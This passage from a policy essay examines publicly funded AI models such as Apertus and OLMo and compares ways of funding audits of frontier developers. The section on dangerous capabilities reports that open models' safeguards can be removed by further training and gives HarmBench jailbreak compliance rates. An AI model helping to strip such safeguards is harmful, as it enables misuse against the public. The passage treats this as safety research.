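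Their best argument is that officials who build and run a model gain practical experience they can't get by regulating from a distance, however good the model turns out to be. They also say that a public model has to be competitive with private ones or risk irrelevance, but that even an unpopular one would train officials, give scientists a platform and help to develop standards. That is a fair reply, but it also implies that a government interested mainly in those benefits could build a smaller model without offering it as a public service.

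They are less definite about how citizens would control the model. They mention public hearings, learning from how people use the service, and a plain vote as options.

The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition of researchers and advocates, sets three conditions in its white paper. Access must be free or at cost, the public must have ultimate control, and funding must be permanent so that no company can later take over what the public paid for. Existing projects most often fail the last condition. For example, the makers of Chatbot Arena turned it into a company.

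The white paper also claims that a public option would make the large companies behave fairly, because consumers would always have a cheap, high-quality alternative. This works only if the public model is high quality. A chatbot two years behind its rivals would give the large companies little reason to cut prices. Companies that give away strong open-weight models probably put more pressure on prices already.

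The network credits the phrase "public AI" to the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, who argued for a public option in a 2023 article in *Foreign Policy*. They want governments to fund models whose builders answer to elected officials, and they expect these models to exist alongside commercial ones.

Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal made a national-security case for publicly owned AI in a 2024 paper for a policy group at Vanderbilt University. They worry that the American government will come to depend on a few companies for the AI it uses in defence and intelligence. Those companies could raise prices once the government can't easily leave, and their commercial interests may differ from the country's. Sitaraman and Pascal want the federal government to own and staff the whole chain, from data centres to models, and to regulate private companies more like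 utilities. Their proposal needs near-frontier performance more than the others do, since an army would not want the second-best system. It would also be the most expensive, and it gives the most power to whoever runs the government.

### Apertus

The fullest test of these ideas so far is Apertus (Latin for "open"). Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and its national supercomputing centre, CSCS, released it in September 2025 in versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training code, the scripts that rebuild the training data and the copies saved during training, under licences that allow commercial use. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, call the larger version the first fully open model at its scale.

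The team's rules on data were much stricter than usual. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated collectors which pages to leave alone. Developers who respect these files normally check them only when they collect a page, so an owner's later objection doesn't affect text already collected. The Swiss team fetched the robots.txt files still available in January 2025 for the two million web domains that contributed the most text (one million English, one million in other languages) and applied them retroactively to everything collected since 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest.

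They also replaced email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers with markers. In nine languages they dropped the 5% of documents that their software rated most toxic, except in a few collections that they already considered clean. The code came from collections with permissive licences. The training text covered 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English.

The team's rules have gaps. They treated a site with no available robots.txt file as willing, so a newspaper that had closed down could not object. An article that its publisher blocked may remain in the data as a copy from another site. The patterns used to detect personal data would not catch a name or a home address. Still, outsiders can find these gaps only because the team published its rules, and they cannot check most company models this way.

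Training took 6.74 × 10^24 operations, within 7% of the rule-of-thumb estimate for a model of this size. The run used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 chips in CSCS's Alps supercomputer and about 6 million chip-hours, not counting failures and restarts. The team estimates that repeating the run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, which comes to 8.8 million chip-hours. That would cost $18 million to $27 million at the commercial rents assumed earlier.

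The Swiss didn't have to rent computing power, because the state already owned the machine. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* lists more than 10 million initial chip-hours for the wider programme, plus 20 million Swiss francs from the body that oversees the federal institutes. Electricity alone cost more than a million francs, according to *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW). The technical report lists a core team of 17 people and about 70 other contributors, many of them at universities. At a company, their salaries would have been a large part of the cost.

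The team had the resources for only one full training run at each size, and made fewer trial runs beforehand than a company would have. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that they set the learning rate (how far training moves the parameters at each step) too low for the 70-billion-parameter model, and they had no time to try other values at that scale. This may be one reason why the larger model improves on the smaller by less than usual. They also tried a less precise number format that ran about 26% faster, but had to return to the more precise one when the model's errors jumped after about 300 billion tokens.

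### Whose values

Public control over Apertus has been modest. The team wrote a "Swiss AI Charter" of 11 principles, based on Swiss constitutional traditions such as neutrality and consensus, and used it to steer the model's answers on controversial subjects. They then asked 163 Swiss residents, recruited through an online panel and a university laboratory, whether chatbots should follow each principle. Among those who passed an attention check and took a side, an average of 97% agreed.

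That result is less impressive than it looks, because few people would object to a chatbot preventing harm or using verified facts. Disagreements begin when two such principles conflict. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored candidate answers against the charter from 1 to 9, and the team didn't ask people to judge any of the model's answers this way. For ordinary subjects, the team used a scoring model built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Both were sensible choices for a small group, since human graders are expensive, but they gave two foreign companies' models some influence on what counts as a good answer for a publicly controlled model. The team plans to open the charter to wider participation, which would bring it closer to the kind of control that Vincent and colleagues have in mind.

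### An experiment with planted text

Because the Swiss team had full control of the training data, it could run an experiment that outsiders can't run on a closed model. Language models sometimes reproduce their training text word for word, which matters for copyright and privacy. An outsider can find that a company's model reproduces a page, but can't tell how many times that page appeared in the training data, or whether a page the model doesn't reproduce was there at all.

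To reduce recitation, the team used the Goldfish objective. In ordinary training, a model learns to predict every token in a passage, but this method skips about 2% of them, chosen by a calculation on the 50 preceding tokens. The same tokens are therefore skipped each time the passage appears, so the model never learns to predict them there. When it later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess those tokens and diverges from the original text.

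The team tested this with old books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. They added some passages to the training data a set number of times, from 1 to 128, and left others out. After training, they gave the model the opening of each passage and compared its next 500 tokens with the original. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was about 0.18 for passages left out of training and 0.19 for those included 128 times. The longest stretch the model reproduced exactly was around 1% of the passage in both cases.

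When the model always chose its most likely next word, it tended to get stuck repeating itself, which would produce a low overlap even if the method had no effect. So the team reran the test with some randomness in the model's word choice. The repetition went away and the overlap stayed low.

The method failed on 22 of 10,672 passages, which had an overlap of 0.7 or more. All 22 came from famous texts such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web contains many copies of these texts with slightly different spacing or line breaks. A difference of one token can change which words the model skips, so it may skip a word in one copy and learn it from another. The method therefore works worst on the most widely copied texts, which for a modern author might well be the ones that matter legally.

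Nobody trained a second 70-billion-parameter model without the Goldfish objective, so the experiment can't show how much the model would have recited without it. But anyone can download the model and the planted passages and check the other results.

### How Apertus compares and who uses it

The table gives percentages from tests that the Apertus team ran on its own model and others, all trained to follow instructions. The company models came out four to nine months before Apertus.

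| Model | Developer | General knowledge, English | General knowledge, 15 languages | Regional knowledge, 44 languages | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public institutions | 69.6 | 62.7 | 58.2 | 30.8 | 47.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Allen Institute for AI | 77.9 | 61.3 | 52.9 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| EuroLLM 22B (preview) | European research consortium | 65.3 | 56.9 | 53.7 | 38.0 | 43.0 |
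| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 87.5 | 77.8 | 71.9 | 60.3 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | Alibaba | 83.7 | 74.8 | 70.6 | 69.2 | 73.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 83.6 | 75.3 | 67.9 | 71.1 | 72.8 |

Apertus leads the fully open models on the multilingual measures, but all three company models beat it on every measure in the comparison. Meta's model even scored higher, 74% to 67%, on a test about Switzerland that the Apertus team wrote. Apertus was better than Meta's model at translating between German and all six written varieties of Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language.

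Before any training to follow instructions, the models were closer in performance. On tests of general language understanding, Apertus 70B averaged 67.5% and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B averaged 67.3%, though Meta's model did better on factual knowledge. Part of the gap in mathematics and programming therefore comes from the later stages of training. The Swiss team had not yet used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, as most of the competing models' developers had. This is encouraging for the team because later training needs much less compute than starting again.

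These were also not the best models companies had in 2025. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Ticino company that uses Apertus, estimated that the model was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Swissinfo, the Swiss broadcaster's news site, reported his estimate in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026). Some early users called Apertus unusable.

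Ibrahim also reports four million downloads in the first year. Downloads are a poor measure of use because one person or an automated program can download a model many times. Better evidence comes from Oleg Lavrovsky, who looks after the Apertus user community and knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derived versions. For example, a government-backed programme in Singapore chose Apertus as a base for a Southeast Asian model because its training data are public.

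The canton of Ticino translates official documents with a version of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model that Artificialy adapted, and its migration office benefits most. The Basel news outlet Bajour runs Apertus on its own equipment to search years of transcripts from Basel's cantonal parliament. Liip, a Zurich agency, has tested Apertus for answering citizens' questions but has not used it in a client project. In Liip's tests, the latest version gave more useful answers but still added too many claims that the sources did not support.

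Most of the successful uses involve sensitive documents or small languages. Sensitive documents need a model that runs locally, which any open-weight model can do. Only Apertus and a few others also come with full information about their training data. This information seems to matter to researchers and some public bodies, but Ibrahim's article gives little sign that it matters to ordinary users.

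The general public could use Apertus too. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) announced a free chat service with over 115,000 chip-hours on machines in at least five countries. That is enough to run about 13 chips for a year, which makes it a useful demonstration but far short of a national service.

In July 2026 the team released Apertus 1.5, which accepts images and audio and reasons better, and it plans to release version 2.0 in 2027. Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, one of the project's leaders, said that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies", according to CSCS (2026). If so, the project has done well as a research subject and a base for specialised tools, and it was never meant to be a public ChatGPT. Some Swiss researchers may still wonder whether it was the best use of the supercomputer. Lavrovsky admits that its large share of public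 computing resources is debated. A repeat run would take 8.8 million chip-hours, enough to train about a dozen sets of interpretability networks for a model of the same size.

### OLMo and OpenEuroLLM

The closest equivalent in the United States is the OLMo series from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. The series began in 2024, and its training data has always been public. Its 32-billion-parameter model in the table has fewer than half as many parameters as Apertus and beats it in English and mathematics, but is weaker in other languages. The institute has used the open training data to build OLMoTrace, which takes seconds to find passages in it that match a model's answer, so a reader can see whether the model copied a sentence.

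The institute began as a private charity, but public money now supports this work. In August 2025 NSF and Nvidia announced $152 million for it to build open models for science, $75 million from NSF and the rest from Nvidia. Nvidia's contribution creates the dependence on a supplier discussed earlier, though a chip company has less reason than OpenAI to dislike a rival model. The third generation of OLMo came out in November 2025. OLMo 3.1 Think, released soon after, is the small model that Stanford HAI compared with Grok 4. The comparison suggests that a well-run non-profit's models can perform nearly as well as companies' models on some tasks. In September 2026 Ibrahim's two examples of properly open models were still OLMo and Apertus.

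OpenEuroLLM, a European Union project, started in February 2025 to build open models covering all the EU's official languages. Its budget is €37.4 million, a little over half of it from the European Commission. Twenty universities, research centres and companies share that sum over three years, which would give each about €620,000 a year if they divided it equally. The project gets its computing power separately, from the EU's public supercomputers.

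OpenEuroLLM published small reference models for 38 languages with a sister project in 2025. OpenEuroLLM's coordinators planned to release the first full models in mid-2026 and the last in early 2028. In late 2026, the project is nearly two-thirds of the way through its term. It is too early to call it a failure, but its 20 partners have to agree on data, design and schedule before they can start a three-month training run. The Swiss project had far fewer organisations to coordinate. EuroLLM, the model in the table, comes from a separate EU-funded group despite the similar name.

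### Campus services that run other people's models

Many universities say they are building their own AI when they are doing something much cheaper, such as adapting existing models. The best-known example is TritonGPT at the University of California, San Diego, which began about three years ago as a student project to support the IT help desk, according to CalMatters, a non-profit newsroom covering California. The university runs open-weight models at its own supercomputer centre, adds its own interface and connects it to campus services. Berkeley and Merced have built chatbots with its help.

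The California Community Colleges want to do the same across the country's largest higher-education system, and in late 2026 they were asking the state for $21 million for the following year. Craig Hayward, who advises the system's chancellor's office on AI, cites lower cost, control of student data, and the ability to measure the service's power and water use. The colleges would use models such as DeepSeek and Kimi from China or Llama and Gemma from America, and link campuses through the fibre network that California's schools and universities already share.

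The proposal promises a "fraction of the cost" of commercial products, but whether that is true depends on the price used for comparison. The University of California's previous contract with OpenAI had a minimum price of $10 per user per month. At that price, $21 million would buy a year's access for 175,000 people, and the colleges have about two million students. California State University's contracts with OpenAI total roughly $56 million and run until 2029. If they cover four years and 450,000 students, that is about $31 per student per year, and $21 million would cover nearly 680,000 students. The colleges' service could still be cheaper, particularly as some of the money would buy equipment that lasts for years, but not by as much as the list prices of commercial subscriptions suggest.

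These services are useful. Chris Lupo of Cal Poly San Luis Obispo pointed out that researchers who run a model themselves don't have to worry about a company changing it in the middle of an experiment. But a campus that downloads Llama knows no more than anyone else about what Meta trained it on. It can't run the planted-text experiment, and it can fix a fault that came from the data only by training the model further. If companies stopped releasing weights, the campuses would be left with ageing models and no way to make new ones. That is probably the best argument for keeping at least one public team that knows how to make them.

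Campuses can offer a chatbot more cheaply by hosting an existing model than by training their own. Llama 3.3 is free to download and beats Apertus on most tests, so a college that only wants a chatbot has no reason to train a model. San Diego's platform offers products from Anthropic and OpenAI alongside open-weight models because some heavy users want them. The University of California announced a new OpenAI deal while it was considering its own system, and its spokesman said that OpenAI's models are more advanced.

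### A "CERN for AI"

Countries that can't afford to build frontier AI models on their own might share the cost. Proposals for a joint laboratory are usually based on CERN, the particle-physics centre near Geneva, which twelve European states founded in 1954. Members pay according to national income, and each has one vote on the council. Together they spend more than a billion Swiss francs a year on machines that none of them would build alone.

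A training run as large as Grok-3's would cost $640 million to $960 million at the rents used earlier, so CERN's whole budget would pay for one or perhaps two a year, with nothing left for staff. Serious proposals therefore call for much larger budgets. In January 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a plan for a European laboratory that would cost €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years. The higher figure is more than nine hundred times OpenEuroLLM's budget. The laboratory would admit countries outside the EU, such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

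In February 2025 the European Commission announced €20 billion towards several "AI gigafactories", very large data centres built with private partners, and likened the scheme to a CERN for AI. Researchers and companies would share the machines, but the scheme has no common laboratory, common staff or jointly governed model. In November 2025 the Commission started RAISE, a €107 million pilot to pool computing, data and talent for scientific uses of AI. Both may be good uses of money, but neither would produce a public frontier model, and nobody has yet set up the laboratory that the think tank described.

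The comparison with CERN fails in ways that affect governance. CERN's founding treaty forbids military work and requires it to publish its results. A laboratory that built a frontier model would struggle to avoid military uses, because a model that can write software can also attack it, and publishing some of its findings would be reckless. CERN could take decades to find the Higgs boson because no company was competing to find it first. A council like CERN's, in which each state has one vote, would be slow to decide whether a model is safe to release, though speed is not the only consideration.

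### Always behind

The usual objection to public models is that they will always lag behind company models, and the evidence mostly supports this. Apertus scored below company models that were already several months old, and its 70-billion-parameter version used about a sixty-eighth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok-3. More money would narrow the gap, but companies are also spending more every year.

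How capable a public model needs to be depends on its purpose. The planted-text experiment would have been just as informative on a weaker model, and Ticino's translators don't need a frontier model. But a public option meant to discipline the large companies does need to be close to the frontier, as do the military systems that Sitaraman and Pascal have in mind. Supporters who cite the success of projects like Apertus to argue for those larger ambitions are relying on evidence about less demanding uses.

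A public model two years behind is poor competition, but it is a reasonable insurance policy against companies no longer releasing weights.

### Racing and dangerous capabilities

Some people worry about what would happen if a public model succeeded. A government laboratory near the frontier would be another competitor, and companies that saw it catching up might test their models less before release. If it published its methods, it would speed up other developers. A country that builds AI for national security also gives its rivals a reason to do the same. This objection applies to the Vanderbilt proposal but not to Apertus, which is too far behind the frontier to make companies hurry.

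Some supporters of a joint laboratory answer that it could replace the race. In a 2023 paper, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational consortium to develop the most advanced AI, with a worldwide ban on anyone else doing so. This would end the race if it worked, but the United States and China would have to join and inspect each other's data centres, and one institution would hold an extraordinary amount of power. Without the ban, a joint laboratory would be another competitor in the race, though possibly a more careful one.

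Public models could also spread dangerous abilities, because their builders usually publish the weights and can't take them back. Hernández-Cano and colleagues, who built Apertus, write that anyone can remove an open model's safeguards with further training. They therefore did not try to make Apertus resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its refusals), and leave that to whoever runs it as a service. Apertus 70B complied with 32% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench test, compared with 39% for Llama 3.3, 23% for OLMo 2 and 11% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The team also tested by hand for help with weapons and for propaganda in small languages, and found nothing that justified delaying the release.

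Their strongest defence is that Apertus adds little to what is already available, since a criminal who wants an open model will download a better one. This argument is convincing for a model well behind the frontier but weakens as public models improve, so an ambitious programme can't rely on it.

Developers can also reduce misuse by controlling what a model is trained on, and fully open projects have an advantage here. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit, and UK AISI, including Stephen Casper, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed text that could help somebody make a biological weapon. The filtered models did about as well on other subjects, and they still lacked the dangerous knowledge after an attacker trained them further on 300 million tokens of the missing material. Ordinary safeguards on open models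 usually fail after much less further training. The filtered models could still use dangerous information included in a prompt, so filtering doesn't help against an attacker who already has the documents. It also works better for facts about viruses than for an ability like hacking, which a model can learn from ordinary programming text.

A public laboratory doesn't have to release its models' weights. Vincent and colleagues accept that openness can conflict with safety, and suggest degrees of transparency, with public auditors seeing more than the public. A laboratory could publish the weights of models like Apertus and keep a more capable one behind an interface, as companies do. Outside researchers would then need the laboratory's permission to study that model's internals, and it would also need an independent audit.

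## Public investment compared with regulation and company-paid audits

Legislatures have to fund public testers every year. A law could instead make AI companies pay for audits. Listed companies already hire and pay the auditors that shareholders rely on, and in July 2026 Illinois extended this arrangement to the largest AI developers.

There are four ways to fund outside scrutiny of AI companies. Taxpayers can fund it, as they do through UK AISI. The law can require each company to hire a private auditor. A levy on developers can pay for testers whom the developers don't choose. Or the companies can volunteer, as they did in the White House accord of September 2026.

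### Illinois: the company hires its auditor

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, although the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws on AI developers. California and New York already required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Only Illinois also requires an outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

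The law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, which the law defines in nearly the same way as the federal draft by Obernolte and Trahan. From 1 January 2028, an independent auditor must check every year whether each developer is complying.

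The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits the audit to one section, which requires a developer to follow its framework, publish reports and not mislead the public about risks. Because the developer writes the framework, it could set a high threshold for calling a model dangerous, and an auditor could then truthfully report full compliance for a model that other experts would consider unsafe.

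Auditors may see all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes. The law has no provision letting them test the models. The company may stop them from taking notes or copying documents. It must publish the report within 30 days but may first remove trade secrets and security details. State officials who ask for the report also get a redacted copy.

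The law's rules on money are better. The company can't make the auditor's pay depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. But the law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic, could audit Anthropic. The company also chooses its auditor and can choose a different one the next year.

The penalties are small, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. By comparison, the EU can fine a developer 3% of its worldwide turnover. The five-person audit team described earlier would cost $1.26 million a year, so a company could in theory save money by skipping its first audit and paying the $1 million fine. Large developers are unlikely to do this, because the bad publicity would cost them more.

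NetChoice (2026), a trade group for internet companies, told Illinois legislators that developers could not comply because frontier audits had no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods. That is mostly true today, but the audits do not begin until 19 months after the testimony, and auditors have little reason to develop methods until someone has to buy an audit. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law.

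### California: standards for auditors, but no compulsory audit

California started with the standards that NetChoice said were missing. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, which OpenAI and Anthropic also backed. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". Applicants must show their expertise, submit their methods and explain how they manage conflicts of interest. Auditors may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but their fees can't depend on the result.

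The law doesn't require any developer to hire one of these organisations, and the office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary. Developers do have a modest incentive to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider that the system went through an audit, although that doesn't decide the case.

SB 813 counts academic institutions and non-profits as possible auditors, so a university group could apply. Company fees would help pay salaries, but SB 813 provides no public money that would let the group turn down work that threatened its independence.

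The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors, funded by fees the auditors pay. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits that the law covers, and anyone can report them for misconduct. Auditors can't seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also shows, would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. Under the final version, an auditor could give a company a favourable report and start negotiating for a job there within days.

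BSA, a trade group for software companies, objected that California should build on national and international standards instead of creating its own, according to MLex (2026). SB 813 partly addresses this by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable. A single national rule would be simpler, and the two companies say they would prefer one. In July, Representatives Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require third-party audits and override state laws on the same subject, but it has not advanced. Virginia and Connecticut are studying or piloting their own schemes.

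### How thorough an audit should be

Neither state specifies how thorough an audit should be. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to make outside audits of frontier developers normal practice. Its proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), sorts audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" by how confident an auditor can be in the conclusion.

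At the lowest audit level, auditors spend a few weeks on one system. They test several versions and settings through the programming interface and see limited private information. A more extensive audit takes months and covers the company's practices as well as its models. The auditors get grey-box access, which falls between black-box and white-box. They also read unredacted safety documents, interview staff from several departments and monitor some activity continuously. At the highest level, verification is continuous and is meant to be reliable enough ("treaty-grade") to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive the auditors.

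The levels can be used to judge existing arrangements. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI are long enough for the more extensive kind of audit, but OpenAI controls which employees Apollo can interview. An Illinois audit could satisfy the law without reaching even the lowest level, because the law doesn't clearly entitle the auditor to test a model. The highest level is still an aspiration because nobody has shown how to verify an AI company that is determined to cheat.

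A legislature could set a minimum level in an audit law. This would improve audit quality more than a register, which only records who may conduct audits.

### What happens when the audited company pays

Financial auditing has the longest record of companies paying for their own scrutiny. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its books and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the next year.

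Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which left companies paying their auditors but changed most of the surrounding rules. Auditors can no longer sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A committee of independent directors hires the auditor, rather than the executives whose figures are under review. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors' work.

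Despite the Enron scandal, the evidence on whether payment corrupts auditors is mixed. Mark DeFond and colleagues found in 2002 that auditors who earned large consulting fees from a client were no less likely to warn that it might fail. An accounting firm has many clients and would lose them all if it lost its reputation, as Arthur Andersen did, so it has a reason not to go easy on any one of them. That reason would be weaker in AI, where an audit firm might have only three or four possible clients and nobody yet knows which auditors deserve a good reputation.

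Supervision hasn't solved the problem either. In 39% of the audits that PCAOB inspectors reviewed in 2024, auditors had signed off without enough evidence, down from 46% the year before. The inspectors pick riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Accountants also have detailed rules about what correct books look like, while AI auditors have no equivalent for a safe model.

The best experiment on company-paid audits comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid the firms that measured their emissions. Esther Duflo and colleagues took their own measurements and found that 59% of factories exceeded the limit for particles, while the auditors had reported only 7%. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers then assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some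 of the measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to wrongly report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment showed that the same auditors can report much more honestly under different rules, but it changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the random assignment, the central fund or the repeat measurements mattered most. Repeating a measurement is easier for smoke than for a language model, because a model's answers vary and its developer may have changed it since the first test.

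### A levy on developers

A levy would apply something like the Gujarat system to AI. The law would define which developers pay. A public body would collect the money, assign testers at a fixed price, and pay a second team to repeat part of the work. University groups could join the pool of testers without taking money from a company or having to please it.

The cost would be modest. Assigning a ten-person team to each of ten developers for a year would cost about $25 million, at the $252,000 per person assumed for the university team. Repeating a fifth of the work would add $5 million. The $30 million levy would equal 0.6% of the developers' combined revenue if each earned only $500 million a year, the minimum in the Illinois law, and most earn far more. Anthropic alone expects to spend at least $200 million a year on embedded evaluation, more than six times the whole levy.

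Illinois has the beginnings of an industry levy. Each large AI developer must pay a "pro rata share" of what the state spends on administering its AI law, although the law doesn't specify whether the shares are equal or depend on size. The money doesn't pay the auditors. American accounting goes further, since its audit regulator, the PCAOB, gets most of its income from a compulsory fee on listed companies.

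Deciding what to tax is harder. The EU charges the largest online platforms for the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing. An AI developer that spends all its income on chips could avoid a similar charge. A charge on revenue would solve this problem, but if it covered the whole company, Google would pay mainly for its advertising business. A charge on training compute would match the risk more closely, but the public body would need reliable figures, which several companies no longer publish.

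A levy provides steadier funding than a yearly budget, but a legislature can still abolish the body that receives it. In 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to close the PCAOB and move its work to the securities regulator. The proposal failed in the Senate on procedural grounds.

### The White House accord

The companies' largest joint promise fits on one page. President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Each company promised four layers of checks:

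- controls that monitor its models during training and use, and stop them from breaking into computer systems;
- an internal team to make sure that the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest.

The president described the accord as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that it doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards, so they will write the rules for their own audits.

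Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly criticises the accord for not specifying who counts as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's company sells AI assessments and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms like hers, but she is right about these omissions. She also gives a good hypothetical example of a misleading independent audit, in which an evaluator agrees to examine only a few controls, finds them sound, and issues a report that customers take as approval of the whole system.

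In December, after a meeting with the White House, the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. An auditor hired at a few weeks' notice, before the company has settled its own controls, will have few standards to audit against.

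No government body can fine a company for ignoring the accord. If a company falsely told its customers that it had met the commitments, the Federal Trade Commission could in principle treat that as deception, but a company can avoid this risk by saying little. Voluntary arrangements have still produced the deepest access so far, at Anthropic.

### The four designs side by side

| Design | Cost to the public | Independence | Access | Expertise | Durability |
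|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax-funded testers | All of it; about $88 million a year for UK AISI | No company money, but ministers can redirect the work | By agreement in Britain and the US; compulsory in the EU | High where pay is flexible; can use classified information | Depends on each budget and government |
| Auditors hired by the company | Supervision only | Company picks and can replace the auditor | Whatever the law or contract allows | Can match market salaries, but the profession is new | Lasts as long as the law |
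| Testers funded by a levy | Little or none | No company picks its tester, but politicians may influence the fund | Needs a legal right of access | Depends on pay, as with tax-funded testers | Steady income until a legislature repeals it |
| Voluntary commitments | None | Company sets the terms | From almost nothing to nearly an employee's | Can be excellent | Company can stop at any time |

The levy does best on cost and independence combined, but no country has tried one for AI testing on this scale. It also wouldn't give anyone access to a company's systems without a separate legal right like the EU's. A sensible mixture of the designs would make companies pay for routine audits and use taxes for work that no company would choose to buy, such as tests for bias or the persuasion studies at UK AISI.

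### The case against a larger state role

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued against government control of AI in June 2026. The general objection is that the state isn't neutral. It buys AI for its armed forces and wants companies to invest at home, and officials who can delay a model for safety reasons can also do so because they dislike its owner or its answers.

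The risk that officials will use oversight to punish companies is a stronger argument against licensing than against public testing. UK AISI can't stop a release, so a minister who wanted to punish a company could do little with it. Gottheimer's bill, which provides for NSA reviews before release, would create a much greater risk. Illinois arguably protects companies better than either, since the state receives a private auditor's report and has to go to court to collect a penalty.

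Governments can also control researchers through money, and their record is worse. The NSF cancelled existing grants in 2025, and in April of that year the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in research funding for Harvard after the university refused its demands over hiring, admissions and governance. A judge ruled the freeze unlawful in September, but by then laboratories had gone months without the money. A university that relied on federal grants to audit AI would face the same risk, just as the testing institutes already risk having their mandates changed.

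AI auditors mostly criticise companies rather than the government, so ministers have less reason to interfere. That protection disappears when the government is the company's customer, or when the audit covers a subject ministers consider political, such as bias. Even a long grant can be cancelled, as the NSF cancellations showed. An endowment is safer because the university already has the money. With annual spending of 4%, an endowment of about $32 million would support one five-person team permanently. Few governments like to pay for decades of work at once, so a mixture of public, charitable and levy money may be more realistic.

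The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, has proposed that the government offer companies relief from antitrust law in return for releasing their models openly. This would appeal to auditors because anyone with enough chips would get white-box access to models that a university could never afford to train. It would also need no new agency and hardly any public money.

Under this trade, the government would also give up one of its main tools for reducing the concentration of power that concerns supporters of public AI. Auditors would still lack the training data and the company's records. The company would have a strong incentive to release an older model and keep its best one private. Antitrust relief is worth most to the largest companies, so those with the least to fear from competition authorities would have little reason to take part. As with any open release, nobody could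 recall a dangerous model.

Critics on the other side worry that public money will end up with the same large companies through cloud contracts and chip purchases. Both groups fear an alliance between the state and the biggest developers. Publishing every grant and test result would help guard against this.

### Why regulators need testers of their own

A regulator that relies entirely on company-paid audits has to trust the auditor's conclusions. From 2028 an emergency management agency in Illinois will receive redacted audit reports and regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. Developers must also tell it about serious incidents within 72 hours. A report's conclusion that a model can't help with a large cyberattack may depend on how long the testers let the model run and whether they gave it suitable tools. An official who has never run such a test won't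 know to ask about these choices. The agency estimates its own costs and bills developers for them, so it could presumably hire a few specialists.

The Volkswagen scandal shows how much a regulator's own laboratory can matter. The company's diesel cars passed the official emissions test because their software recognised the test and turned the pollution controls fully on. In 2014, using less than $100,000 from a non-profit, researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars on the road and found that one emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The California Air Resources Board, the state's pollution regulator, repeated the tests in its own laboratory and rejected Volkswagen's explanations. Volkswagen confessed in 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for the next year's models.

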